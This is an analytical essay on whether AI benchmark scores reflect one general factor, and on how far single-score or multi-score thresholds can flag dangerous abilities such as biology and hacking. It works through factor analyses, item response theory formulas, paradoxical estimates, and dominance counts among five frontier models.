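The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's analysis of the data behind its own index. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component explains about half the variance.

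| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 popular benchmarks | 75% of all variance |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | 6 averages of 67 creativity tests | 81.5% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of one benchmark | 72% of shared variance |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% of all variance |

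### What the percentages depend on

Kearns's 72% is the largest factor's share of the variance the tests have in common, so it excludes variance specific to each test. If the tests had 60% of their variance in common, that factor would explain only 43% of the total.

The results also depend on the scale of the scores. Weak models bunch together near the score for random guessing and strong ones near 100%, so Kearns also converted the scores to a logistic scale that stretches out both ends. Instead of the factor with a 72% share, the analysis then produced two large factors with 41% and 37%, and a third with 14%. Kearns attributes the original factor to model size, but this split appeared even without size in the equations, and adding size changed the shares by at most one percentage point.

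Model size explains part of the overlap. When Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size would predict, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Most of the correlation remained, and the new factors could correlate with one another, so there may still be a general factor above them, as there can be above Thurstone's separate abilities.

Averaging tests before the analysis makes the general factor look larger, because it cancels out much of the variation specific to each test. Suppose 66 tests all have a correlation of 0.25 with one another. Analysing the 66 scores separately gives a first component that explains 26% of the variance. Sorting the tests at random into six groups of 11 and analysing the group averages gives one that explains 82%. Beaty and colleagues could therefore have obtained their 81.5% from creativity tests that correlate only weakly. Their result is good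 evidence that a model's average in one creative area predicts its average in another, but much weaker evidence about its performance on any single task.

A general factor usually explains less of performance when the tests are more varied. Epoch's data include benchmarks on operating a computer, playing games and understanding video, as well as the usual questions on science, mathematics and programming. Epoch also estimated missing scores from those of similar models, so its figure of one half is rough.

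Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models, a very small sample, three kinds of test that psychologists use on people. The combined results correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but one of the tests, a set of picture puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. Anyone who built an index by keeping the tests that agree best would drop the puzzles. Shalizi criticised intelligence testing for choosing tests this way.

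### A general factor with specific ones beside it

Even when one general factor explains much of AI performance, smaller factors can still matter. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six accounts of how abilities are related, using the individual answers of more than 4,000 open-weight models on six benchmarks. They fitted each account to repeated samples of questions and checked how well it predicted answers they had held back. In the last column, 0.5 means the predictions were no better than guessing and 1 means they were perfect.

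| Account | Misfit to the correlations (lower is better) | Prediction of held-back answers |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor and nothing else | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
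| The same, but with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues preferred the fifth account, called a bifactor model. Each answer depends on the general factor and on one factor specific to the benchmark:

chance of success = logistic function of (a × general factor + b × specific factor − difficulty)

The weights a and b differ from question to question. The sixth account fits the correlations slightly better but predicts new answers much worse, which suggests it has fitted noise. One general factor alone does fairly well, at 0.90.

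None of the six accounts explained all the links between questions. The more flexible ones fitted well even after Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the questions among the benchmarks, so a benchmark's name is only a rough guide to the abilities it tests.

The general and specific factors also correlate with different features of a model. On Hardy and colleagues' scale, a tenfold increase in a model's parameters goes with a rise of 1.05 in the general factor, a rise of 0.52 in the factor specific to MMLU-Pro (a test of knowledge), and almost no change in the factors specific to two hard reasoning benchmarks. Models with a chat format for following instructions score 1.82 higher on the factor specific to instruction-following and 0.22 lower on the general factor. These are comparisons between different models, so they don't prove that the training caused the differences, but they fit the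 worry that a developer could raise one ability greatly without changing the general score.

### Near copies in the sample

Kearns and Hardy et al. both took their data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Many entries are slightly altered versions of the same few models, or blends of them. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) found that 1,000 models from the leaderboard included 869 distinct ones, covering only 50 combinations of model family and size.

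Counting copies as independent models makes results look more certain than they are. A measured correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.64 with 1,000 independent models, but from 0.39 to 0.75 with 50. Copies can also distort the factors. If people had submitted 300 versions of one model that was good at mathematics and poor at law, the two subjects would seem less closely related than they are.

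Paquin and Jain analysed MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. They fitted an item response theory model with two abilities, one for science and mathematics and one for everything else, and estimated the correlation between them at 0.965. They argue, correctly, that a single MMLU score mixes two abilities, because the correlation is reliably below 1. But it is about as high as the correlation between two subjects is likely to be, so for setting a threshold the two are close to a single ability.

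The warning about rankings is also milder than it first seems. Of the top 50 models on the whole exam, 22% fall out of the top 50 in science and mathematics, but those subjects supply less than a quarter of the questions. A random set of questions of the same size would displace 14% of the top 50, and a random set of whole subjects would displace about 22%.

The exceptions are more worrying than the average, because a safety threshold has to deal with every model that reaches the public. Across 1,000 models the two abilities are very highly correlated, and for most models they are almost equal. The gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.19, but for Qwen2-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it is 0.88 in favour of science and mathematics.

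### The dimension that Epoch called Claudiness

Epoch AI found a second component after the general one, but it was barely larger than random data would give. Models that are good at long computer tasks score high on it, and models that are good at interpreting video and at the hardest mathematics score low. The five highest scorers were all Claude models from Anthropic and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness".

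A component this small could be due to chance, but Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) later supported part of it by comparing Claude models' scores in each subject with their general scores. Most generations, including recent ones, scored higher in software engineering than they did generally. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.

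Epoch uses Claudiness to weigh two explanations of the general factor. In what it calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves a model at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do it all because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. It considers developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries stronger evidence, though not conclusive.

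A threshold on a single score is much safer if the general factor is inherent to AI models, because then nobody could build a model that was excellent at virology and mediocre at everything else. If the factor instead depends on developers' choices, it lasts only as long as they keep improving all abilities together. A company or government that wanted only one ability could neglect the others, and its model might never reach the threshold.

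### The factor among the strongest models

All of these samples mix weaker and stronger models, which by itself makes a general factor larger. Epoch AI cites METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL. Across the benchmarks Epoch compared, the median rank correlation was 0.73, and it was nearly as high between benchmarks in different subjects as between those in the same subject. But Epoch warns that correlations tend to be higher when benchmarks cover models with a wide range of release dates, and that tests given only to recent models may disagree more.

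The same arithmetic that weakened Spearman's correlations among his best pupils applies here. Suppose a general factor has 75% of the variance, specific strengths have the other 25%, and both follow a normal distribution. Among the top tenth of models on the general factor, only about 17% of its original variance remains, while the specific strengths vary as much as before:

general factor's share = (0.75 × 0.17) / (0.75 × 0.17 + 0.25) = 34%

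A factor that explains most of the differences across the whole sample would then explain only a third of the differences among the leading models, even though no model had changed. This result is calculated rather than measured, but it shows why a figure such as 75% can't be assumed to apply to them.

Hardy and colleagues ranked the leaderboard again by their estimate of the general factor. Only one of the models originally in the top 1% stayed there, but about 90% of those in the top 10% kept their place in that group. Some of this reshuffling is trivial, because many of the leading entries are near copies with almost equal scores. The choice of ranking would have mattered much more for a cut-off meant to catch the top 1% than for one meant to catch the top 10%.

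Kearns tried to predict a model's score on each of the 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard from its scores on the other 18. For each part, Kearns fitted the equations to the models that scored in the bottom 80% and tested them on the top 20%. Kearns's preferred method was more accurate for the top models than for the rest on 13 parts and less accurate on the other six. On the puzzle about liars, its squared error was ten times as large for the top models as for the rest. Results from weaker models can therefore predict those of the strongest models well for most abilities and very badly for a few, and the average across abilities does not show which ones those are.

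The sample in Beaty and colleagues is closer to today's frontier, since all 83 models came out between 2024 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first overall, but Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, ranked first in problem solving without reaching the top five in any other area. Google's small Gemma 4 was in the top five in three areas but ninth overall. The leader changed from one area to the next even though one factor explained 81.5% of the variance.

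### Predicting dangerous abilities

Even if the factor held among the strongest models, it would be of little use for safety unless it also predicted dangerous abilities. Most factor studies cover school subjects, programming and puzzles. General scores vary considerably in how well they predict abilities outside that range. Beaty and colleagues found that creativity had a rank correlation of 0.62 with MMLU-Pro across 57 models, and of 0.55 with a test of abstract reasoning across 82 models.

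The difference between a correlation of 0.6 and one of 0.9 is large in practice. Suppose that both scores follow a normal distribution and that the dangerous level of an ability is one standard deviation above the average, which about 16% of models reach. The table gives the chance that a model with only an average general score reaches the dangerous level:

| Correlation | Where a correlation of this size appears | Chance |
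|---|---|---|
| 0.965 | Science and other subjects in MMLU (Paquin and Jain) | 1 in 15,000 |
| 0.90 | A typical benchmark and the ECI (Epoch AI) | 1 in 90 |
| 0.62 | Creativity and MMLU-Pro (Beaty and colleagues) | 1 in 10 |

The middle figure makes the ECI look better than it is, because each benchmark is part of the index. Even so, one benchmark's correlation with the ECI was only 0.46. The top figure is also too optimistic, because models like Qwen2-72B are more common than a normal distribution would predict.

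OpenAI's published results allow a small check in biology. GPT-6 Astra's ECI is 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but neither model led on all of SecureBio's tests, so the general score was not enough to tell which was stronger in biology.

The ECI was a better guide to hacking and AI research, where Astra was ahead as its score suggested, but it gave little indication of how far ahead. Four ECI points equal about three months of progress at the rate from 2024 to 2025, yet Astra solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's hardest hacking challenges as Sol. Two models from one company can't establish a correlation, but they show that a modest rise in the general score can accompany a large jump in one dangerous capability.

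The ECI contains almost no tests of hacking, so Epoch had to add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to produce a separate hacking score, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. The method puts each subject's scores on the same scale as the general index, so they all rise at the same overall pace. A model whose hacking score is well above its general score is unusually good at hacking for its generation. But if every model's hacking skill had grown twice as fast as its other abilities, the difference would not show up in these scores.

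### Data that would settle the question

A first test for hacking could use existing data. Anyone could take models from a single year that have both a general and a cybersecurity score from Epoch AI, keep one version of each, and calculate the correlation between the two scores. If the correlation stayed near 0.9 within each year, the case for a general threshold on hacking would be much stronger. If it fell to 0.5, a general score would mostly reflect the year a model came out.

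Measuring the correlation between models' abilities in biology and AI research would require giving every frontier model the same tests in both fields, with the same tools and the same amount of time to reason. Developers would also have to supply versions that don't refuse dangerous requests. Otherwise a capable model with strict safeguards would look weak in biology, and the measured correlation would be too low.

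The shortage of frontier models limits what any such study could prove. With 20 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.55 to 0.92, so the warning could be either reliable or poor. Researchers could combine several years of data if they compared each model only with others of its own generation. Adding hundreds of altered copies of existing models would not make up for the shortage, because the copies would not be independent.

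Correlations among existing models would also not show which of Epoch's two worlds is real. Epoch suggests checking whether an unusual ability that developers have not trained for rises with the general score, but outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. A developer could test this more directly by training copies of one model intensively in a single harmless speciality and checking whether their other scores also rise.

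## Whether strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another

A weighted sum of abilities can give the same score to a model with one great strength and one weakness as to a model that is fairly good at both. That is fair if the strength makes up for the weakness, as it may when someone who has forgotten a formula is clever enough to derive it. But some tasks require every skill at once. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) gives the example of the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x. A pupil who understands equations but not fractions can't solve it, however good they are at equations. If a harmful task also requires every skill, a threshold on the weighted sum will catch some lopsided models that would fail at the task and miss some balanced ones that would succeed.

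### Adding abilities or multiplying chances

Multidimensional item response theory extends the one-ability formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to several abilities. It has one family of formulas for abilities that can replace each other and another for abilities that can't. For two abilities, θ1 and θ2, simple versions are:

compensatory: chance of success = logistic(θ1 + θ2 − 2)

non-compensatory: chance of success = logistic(θ1) × logistic(θ2)

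The full versions also give each question its own weights and difficulties. Two invented profiles show how far the formulas can differ:

| Profile | θ1 | θ2 | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 3 | −1 | 50% | 26% |
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 50% | 53% |

Both profiles add up to 2, so the compensatory formula gives both a 50% chance. Under the non-compensatory formula, the lopsided profile has a 95% chance on the first part of the task but only 27% on the second, or 26% overall. The balanced profile has 73% on each part, or 53% overall.

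Which improvements matter also depends on the formula. Adding 2 to either ability of the lopsided profile raises its total equally. Under the non-compensatory formula, however, adding 2 to its strong ability raises its chance only from 26% to 27%, while adding 2 to its weak one raises it to 70%. Fixing a model's one weakness could therefore make it far more dangerous while raising its total score only modestly.

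The term "non-compensatory" is a slight exaggeration. *On Compensation in Multidimensional Response Modeling* (van der Linden, 2011) proves that abilities compensate for one another to some extent in any formula where more ability never lowers the chance of success. Under the multiplying formula, the balanced profile could keep its 53% chance with less of the second ability if it had more of the first. But even an unlimited first ability could make up only for a fall from 1 to 0.14 in the second. The practical disagreement is therefore about how much a strength can make up for. If it can make up for any weakness, the trigger region should have a straight, slanting edge, like the region for an average. If it can make up for very little, the edge should be close to the corner shape of the "both" rule.

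### Telling the two families apart

Researchers can fit both formulas to the same set of answers and check which one better predicts answers they held back. But the formulas disagree mainly about test-takers who are strong in one ability and weak in the other, and these may be rare. If two abilities are unrelated and follow a normal distribution, one person in eight is in the top quarter for one and the bottom quarter for the other. If their correlation is 0.965, the figure Paquin and Jain estimated for science and other subjects in MMLU, fewer than one in a million is. Even a huge set of answers could then contain almost no evidence about which formula is right.

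Non-compensatory formulas are also harder to fit. *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (Tamano and Mochihashi, 2026) cites earlier work showing that these formulas need many test-takers and still produce less precise estimates. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018) reports an attempt to use one on a physics test. The formula would have doubled the number of quantities to estimate, and the calculation did not converge.

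Many researchers therefore use the compensatory formula by default, which often does little harm. *The impact of ignoring the partially compensatory relation between ability dimensions* (Buchholz and Hartig, 2018) found that using the wrong formula had a negligible effect on scores in simulations where abilities followed a normal distribution. But when the simulations included more lopsided profiles, the compensatory formula greatly underestimated high abilities that were paired with a low one.

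Tamano and colleagues explain that this happens because a learner with one strong skill and one weak skill fails many of the questions that need both. Under the compensatory formula, the strong skill should have been enough, so these failures lower the estimate of that skill. Tamano and colleagues simulated a million learners and 120 questions, 100 of which needed both skills. The formula underestimated the first skill by an average of 0.39 standard deviations for learners in the top quarter for that skill and the bottom quarter for the second.

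This error is particularly bad for a vector threshold, which exists largely to catch models that are strong in one ability and weak in another. Suppose the biology cut-off is 1 standard deviation above average, and a model's true biology ability is 1.3 but its hacking is poor. An error of that size would put its estimated biology ability at about 0.9, so the biology safeguards would not apply to it.

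Whether strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another can also vary between questions on the same test. *An Optimal Choice of Cognitive Diagnostic Model* examined seven questions in a listening test that each required several skills. Strength in one skill could compensate for weakness in another in four of them, but not in the other three. Harmful tasks may vary in the same way, so experts would have to examine each route to harm separately.

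### Two abilities in planning puzzles

Most factor studies of AI can't help with this choice. All six accounts that Hardy and colleagues compared add abilities together, so they assume compensation instead of testing it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, did test it, using 1,040 puzzles about sequences of actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal. They ran eleven open-weight models, most of them in three ways: answering directly, reasoning step by step, and working as an agent that keeps notes in files. They then compared formulas:

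| Formula | Error in predicting held-back answers | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.357 | 84.7% |
| Two abilities, compensatory | 0.353 | 84.7% |
| Two abilities, non-compensatory | 0.325 | 86.1% |

Adding a second ability hardly improved the predictions when it could make up for weakness in the first, but it helped more when the puzzles required both. Huang and colleagues interpret one ability as checking whether an action is possible and what it would change, and the other as working out which situations can be reached. Larger models and longer reasoning considerably improved the first of these but barely changed the second.

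The improvement in prediction is modest, and the eleven models come from only three families, with at most 27 billion parameters each. The frontier models that safety policies cover might not have this weakness. Still, the study shows that a higher average can hide a skill that has stopped improving, and that researchers can sometimes use AI answers to distinguish between the two kinds of formulas.

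### When a right answer lowers an estimate

When a test uses the same questions to estimate several abilities, a right answer can lower the estimate of one of them. *Paradoxical Results in Multidimensional Item Response Theory* (Hooker, Finkelman and Schwartzman, 2009) describes this effect.

*A simple descriptive method for multidimensional item response theory* (Schollmeyer, Jansen and Augustin, 2017) quotes a story about two friends who take a university entrance exam that requires them to reach a cut-off in both language and analysis. Jane and Jill give the same answers to every question except the last, which Jane gets right and Jill gets wrong. Yet Jill passes and Jane fails. The last question required excellent analysis but little language, so Jane's right answer shows that she is very good at analysis. Her earlier mistakes must then have come from poor language skills, so her language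 estimate falls below the cut-off.

The same thing can happen to an AI model. Suppose it answers 20 mixed questions that draw equally on biology and hacking, and 10 that need only hacking:

chance on a mixed question = logistic(biology + hacking − 2)

chance on a hacking question = logistic(hacking)

The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the abilities that make the observed answers most probable. If the model gets 10 of the 20 mixed questions right, its two estimates must add up to 2, because that gives a 50% chance. The hacking questions then determine how much of the 2 is hacking:

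| Hacking questions right | Hacking estimate | Biology estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 0.61 |

With cut-offs of 1 for biology and 1.5 for hacking, a model with 8 right answers needs no safeguards. Changing one of those answers to a wrong one moves the model across the biology cut-off, so it then needs the biology safeguards.

Hooker and colleagues proved that maximum likelihood is bound to produce such results under the most popular compensatory formulas, which use a weighted sum, unless every question measures only one ability. Finkelman, Hooker and Wang (2010), in *Prevalence and Magnitude of Paradoxical Results in Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, found the same effect in a real test of reading, writing and listening for children learning English. When they assumed that the abilities were unrelated, most of the 2,500 children they scored could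 have raised an estimate noticeably by getting more questions wrong. Assuming a correlation of 0.8 removed most of the problem, although some children who failed would still have passed with more mistakes. But assuming a strong correlation also pulls each child's two estimates together, which defeats the purpose of estimating the abilities separately.

Several psychometricians deny that anything is wrong with this effect. Reckase and Luo, in *A Paradox by Another Name Is Good Estimation*, point out that the extra answer improves the estimates even when one of them falls. Van Rijn and Rijmen (2012), in *A Note on Explaining Away and Paradoxical Results*, show that the effect is an instance of explaining away. If the lawn is wet, it has probably rained, but learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely. In the same way, evidence that a model is strong at hacking leaves less of its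 success to be explained by skill in biology. Van der Linden argues that the effect is a general feature of estimating several quantities together and only looks unfair.

Schollmeyer and colleagues reply that this defence depends on the formula being right, including the number of abilities it assumes, and that nobody can test this rigorously. If Jane's exam measured more than language and analysis, failing her might be a mistake.

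The defenders are right about estimation, because a model that is better at hacking needs less biology to solve half of the mixed questions. But it still solves half of them, so if the dangerous tasks resemble the mixed questions, one more right answer about hacking is no reason to drop the biology safeguards. The guarantee that improving a model never releases its developer from a duty holds for the model's true abilities, but it can fail when those abilities are estimated this way.

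A developer can avoid the problem by using different questions for each ability, as most current tests of biology and hacking do. This is harder for long, realistic tasks, which mix many skills. The developer could instead set the threshold on success at these mixed tasks. Schollmeyer and colleagues propose comparing answers directly. One test-taker counts as at least as successful as another if each question the second solved can be paired with one at least as hard that the first solved, without using any question twice. Under this rule, Jane always ranks at least as high as Jill. The method leaves some pairs of test-takers unranked, but a policy could still use it as a check, by never giving a model lighter duties than a less successful one.

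### Passing every test, any test or on the total

Examiners who have several scores for each candidate can require a pass in every subject, accept a pass in any one, or set one pass mark for the total. Measurement error affects each rule differently. Douglas and Mislevy (2010), in *Estimating Classification Accuracy for Complex Decision Rules Based on Multiple Scores*, developed a simulation method for calculating how often such rules misclassify people, though in simple cases the rate can be calculated by multiplication alone.

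Suppose each test has a 5% chance of putting a model on the wrong side of its cut-off, and that errors on different tests are independent. A model that is truly below every cut-off escapes an "any" rule only if every test is right about it:

chance of a false alarm = 1 − 0.95^(number of tests)

If each test independently gives a wrong result 5% of the time, an "any" rule will falsely flag a model that is below every cut-off 5% of the time with one test, 14% with three and 40% with ten. An "all" rule is equally likely to miss a model that is above every cut-off, because one wrong result is enough to clear it.

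Averaging the scores lets errors cancel out. If the safe model is equally far below all ten cut-offs, the chance that its average comes out above the average cut-off is about one in ten million. But this precision helps only if the average is the right thing to measure.

Safety policies use an "any" rule across dangers, which is correct because a model needs only one dangerous ability to cause a catastrophe. But if ten independent tests each wrongly flag 5% of harmless models, two in five harmless models would trigger unnecessary safeguards. The developer could raise every cut-off until the overall false-alarm rate fell to 5%. If errors follow a normal distribution and each test originally missed 5% of dangerous models, each would then miss about 24%. Retesting a model only on the abilities for which it was flagged works better. If a model must exceed the same cut-off twice, the overall false-alarm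 rate falls to about 2.5%, and each test misses about 10% of dangerous models.

An "all" rule seems to suit the steps within one route to harm if an attacker needs every step, but with five steps tested separately, it would miss 23% of the models that can do all five. Such misses are the more serious kind of error here because they leave dangerous models without safeguards. Testing the whole route at once avoids this build-up of errors. If nobody can run the full test, a developer could set a lower cut-off for each step.

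These calculations change if the errors are not independent. If testers give a model poor tools, all of its scores will probably be too low. Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every test, and even an "any" rule could then miss a dangerous model.

### Missing skills supplied from outside

An "all" rule also assumes that the model works alone. In practice, an attacker could use ordinary software for one step, do another personally, or ask a second AI model. The two invented profiles show how much this can matter. Suppose a task needs both skills, and whoever is better at each part does it:

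| Who uses the model | Lopsided model (3, −1) | Balanced model (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A novice, weak at both skills (−1, −1) | 26% | 53% |
| A specialist in the second skill (−1, 3) | 91% | 70% |

A novice could do more harm with the balanced model and the specialist could do more with the lopsided one, so no single boundary can be right for both users. If many people already have the second skill, a threshold that requires the model to have both skills is too lenient, and the duty should depend on the first skill alone.

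Current policies partly address this by specifying the type of user, as OpenAI does with its separate biology levels for helping novices and helping experts. Testers then know which skills to assume the attacker already has, so a model's low score on one of those skills should not reassure them.

A second model can replace the specialist. If one model has the profile (3, −1) and another has (−1, 3), each succeeds 26% of the time alone, and together they succeed 91% of the time. Incomparable models are the most likely to complement each other this way, because each is stronger than the other in at least one ability. A developer that cleared a model because it was weak at hacking might need to reconsider when another company releases a model that is good at hacking.

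The 91% depends on one partner passing its work to the other without loss, which often doesn't happen. Huang and colleagues tested this by doing for models the part of a puzzle they were worst at. On questions about whether a situation could be reached, Qwen3.5-27B, a model from Alibaba, was right 57% of the time with its own step-by-step reasoning. Given a complete and correct list of reachable situations, it was right 70% of the time. When it had to write and run a program to produce the list, it was right only 35% of the time, mostly because it translated the puzzle into code incorrectly.

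A partner can make up for a model's weakness, but only if the partner's work is reliable and the model can use it. An incomplete list made the model do worse than no list, and a list with misleading errors lowered its accuracy by 23 percentage points. Even complete lists barely helped with two other kinds of question that depended on the same weak ability. For seven of the eight models on which agent software worked properly, using it to take notes in files gave no overall improvement over ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

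A partner can also supply some skills more easily than others. A person can order laboratory materials for a model because that is a separate step with a clear result. Avoiding detection during a cyberattack is not a separate step, because it affects every action the attacker takes. A partner would therefore find it harder to make up for GPT-6 Astra's average of 52% at avoiding detection than for an equally poor score at choosing a target.

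Developers could measure whether strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another by supplying one correct step at a time, for each route to harm, and recording how much the model's success improves. OpenAI's browser tests already do something similar, because they gave Astra known flaws and it only had to exploit them. If supplying a step sharply raises success, the model was weak at that step and its other strengths had not made up for it. The developer would then need to find out how easily an attacker could get that step from someone else.

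## How often neither of two models dominates the other

Defenders of scalar thresholds can accept that some models have opposite strengths but argue that such pairs are rare. A single cut-off will rarely go wrong if, in almost every pair of models, one is better at everything. How often one model dominates the other in this way depends on how many abilities count, how closely they are correlated and how precisely they can be measured.

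### The chance of dominance

Suppose first that the abilities are unrelated. Model X has an even chance of beating model Y on each of d abilities, so it beats Y on all of them with a chance of (1/2)^d. Y has the same chance of beating X on all of them, which gives

chance that one dominates the other = 2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1−d)

This is 50% for two abilities, 25% for three and one in 512 for ten.

Correlation makes dominance more likely. For two abilities that follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of ρ,

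chance that one dominates the other = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

On a chart with X's lead in biology on one axis and its lead in hacking on the other, one model dominates if the point falls in the top right or bottom left quarter. Stretching the chart until the two leads are uncorrelated and equally spread makes the point equally likely to lie in any direction from the center. It also widens both of those quarters from 90° to 90° + arcsin(ρ), where ρ is the original correlation between the leads. At a correlation of 0.75, each covers about 138.6° and together they take up 77% of the circle, so neither model dominates in about 23% of cases.

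With more abilities, one can treat X's lead in each as a shared part g, which comes from the general factor, plus a part specific to that ability. If all the correlations equal ρ, then

chance that one dominates the other = 2 × average over g of Φ(g × √(ρ/(1−ρ)))^d

where g follows a standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. Numerical integration gives these results:

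| Correlation | 2 abilities | 3 abilities | 5 abilities | 10 abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 65% | 53% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 78% | 71% | 61% |

If ten abilities all correlate with one another at 0.75, the first principal component accounts for 77.5% of the variance, slightly more than the general factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found in ten popular benchmarks. Yet in 60% of pairs neither model dominates the other, because a model that is slightly behind on one ability does not dominate even if it is far ahead on the other nine.

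These figures apply to two models picked at random from the whole population. If the general factor explained only a third of the variance among leading models, as in the earlier calculation for the top tenth, one model would dominate the other across ten abilities in about one pair in eleven.

### Five leading models

A table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* makes it possible to count real pairs. Seven of its benchmarks cover all five of the models it compares, which include Google's Gemini 4 Carbon:

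| Benchmark (score in %) | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 49.1 | 32.4 | 45.5 | 42.8 | 41.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 69.9 | 56.3 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 51.4 | 31.4 | 42.5 | 41.4 | 53.9 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research) | 74.6 | 52.6 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 64.8 |
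| OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer) | 89.3 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 81.5 |
| AA-Briefcase (office work) | 66.1 | 61.5 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 61.8 |
| Chartography (reading charts) | 73.4 | 44.8 | 64.4 | 71.0 | 72.5 |

Five models form ten pairs. Fable 5.2 dominates Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Astra, and the other seven pairs are incomparable. One model therefore dominates the other in 30% of pairs, close to the 25% that the formula gives for seven abilities with a correlation of 0.5, but five models are far too few to estimate a correlation this way.

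The count depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On the two programming tests alone, one model dominates in nine of the ten pairs, and only Opus 5.5 and Astra are incomparable. Fable 5.2 would dominate all four rivals if AutomationBench were left out. Adding tests can make more pairs incomparable, so critics of scalar thresholds can support their case with a longer list of tests and defenders with a shorter one. Anthropic chose these benchmarks to present a new product, not to sample the abilities that matter for safety.

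The same page has three rows closer to dangerous abilities, two on hacking and one on protein design. Only three models have results in all three rows, and all are from Anthropic: Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 without safeguards. The Mythos models are versions of Fable with lighter safeguards. Mythos 5.2 comes first in every row, Opus 5.5 second and Mythos 5.1 third, so no pair is incomparable. This is mild evidence for a single scale, but one company's models probably resemble one another more than they resemble a competitor's. The page also gives one hacking score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but each company's score on that test comes from different tasks, so GPT-6 Cyber cannot be ranked against the others.

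### Near-ties and false incomparability

Opus 5.5 would dominate Fable 5.1 if Fable 5.1 did not score 0.3 points higher on AA-Briefcase. The benchmark also has an Elo rating, based on head-to-head comparisons, on which Opus 5.5 is well ahead, at 1800 against 1669. If Elo were used instead, Opus 5.5 would dominate Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.2, with an Elo of only 1785, would no longer dominate Opus 5.5. One dominated pair would replace another, so the total would still be three out of ten.

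Measurement error is often larger than gaps like this. In an earlier set of results for Terminal-Bench-Science, the standard error was 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, according to the AI software company Vellum. If two scores have independent standard errors of 4 points each, the standard error of the gap between them is about 5.7 points, so the gap must exceed 11 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. Fable 5.2's lead of 6.5 points over Astra on that test could therefore be due to chance, which makes its dominance over Astra uncertain. Comparing the models task by task could give a more precise answer, because both would have faced the same easy and hard tasks.

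Measurement error is more likely to hide real dominance than to create the appearance of dominance where there is none. Suppose X is truly 5 points better than Y on all seven tests, and every score has a standard error of 4 points. X will score higher on any one test 81% of the time, but on all seven only 23% of the time (0.81^7 ≈ 0.23). In nearly all other cases, the two models will look incomparable. Adding more tests of the same precision makes this worse.

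Differences in how a test is run add further uncertainty. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, put Astra 7.1 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks for agents. The gap was only 1.9 points in OpenAI's own table, as reproduced by Vellum.

One remedy is to call two models incomparable only if each leads the other by a clear margin on at least one test. With a margin of 5 points, the number of incomparable pairs in Anthropic's table falls from seven to three: Fable 5.1 and Astra, Opus 5.5 and Astra, and Opus 5.5 and Gemini. With a margin of 11 points, none are left. The table therefore contains much weaker evidence of incomparability than a simple count suggests. But the 11-point result doesn't prove that one model in each pair is better at everything, since a 9-point lead may well be real.

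A single score has the same problem with near-ties. At the end of 2025, the uncertainty intervals on Epoch AI's index were too wide to show reliably which model was best.

### Rankings after the same training

Some incomparability in benchmark scores has little to do with underlying ability. One model may beat another on a benchmark because its developer happened to train it on similar questions. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage. For each of 24 benchmarks, they trained 61 open-weight models on practice material before testing them. This required 1,464 separately trained models, one for each combination of model and benchmark.

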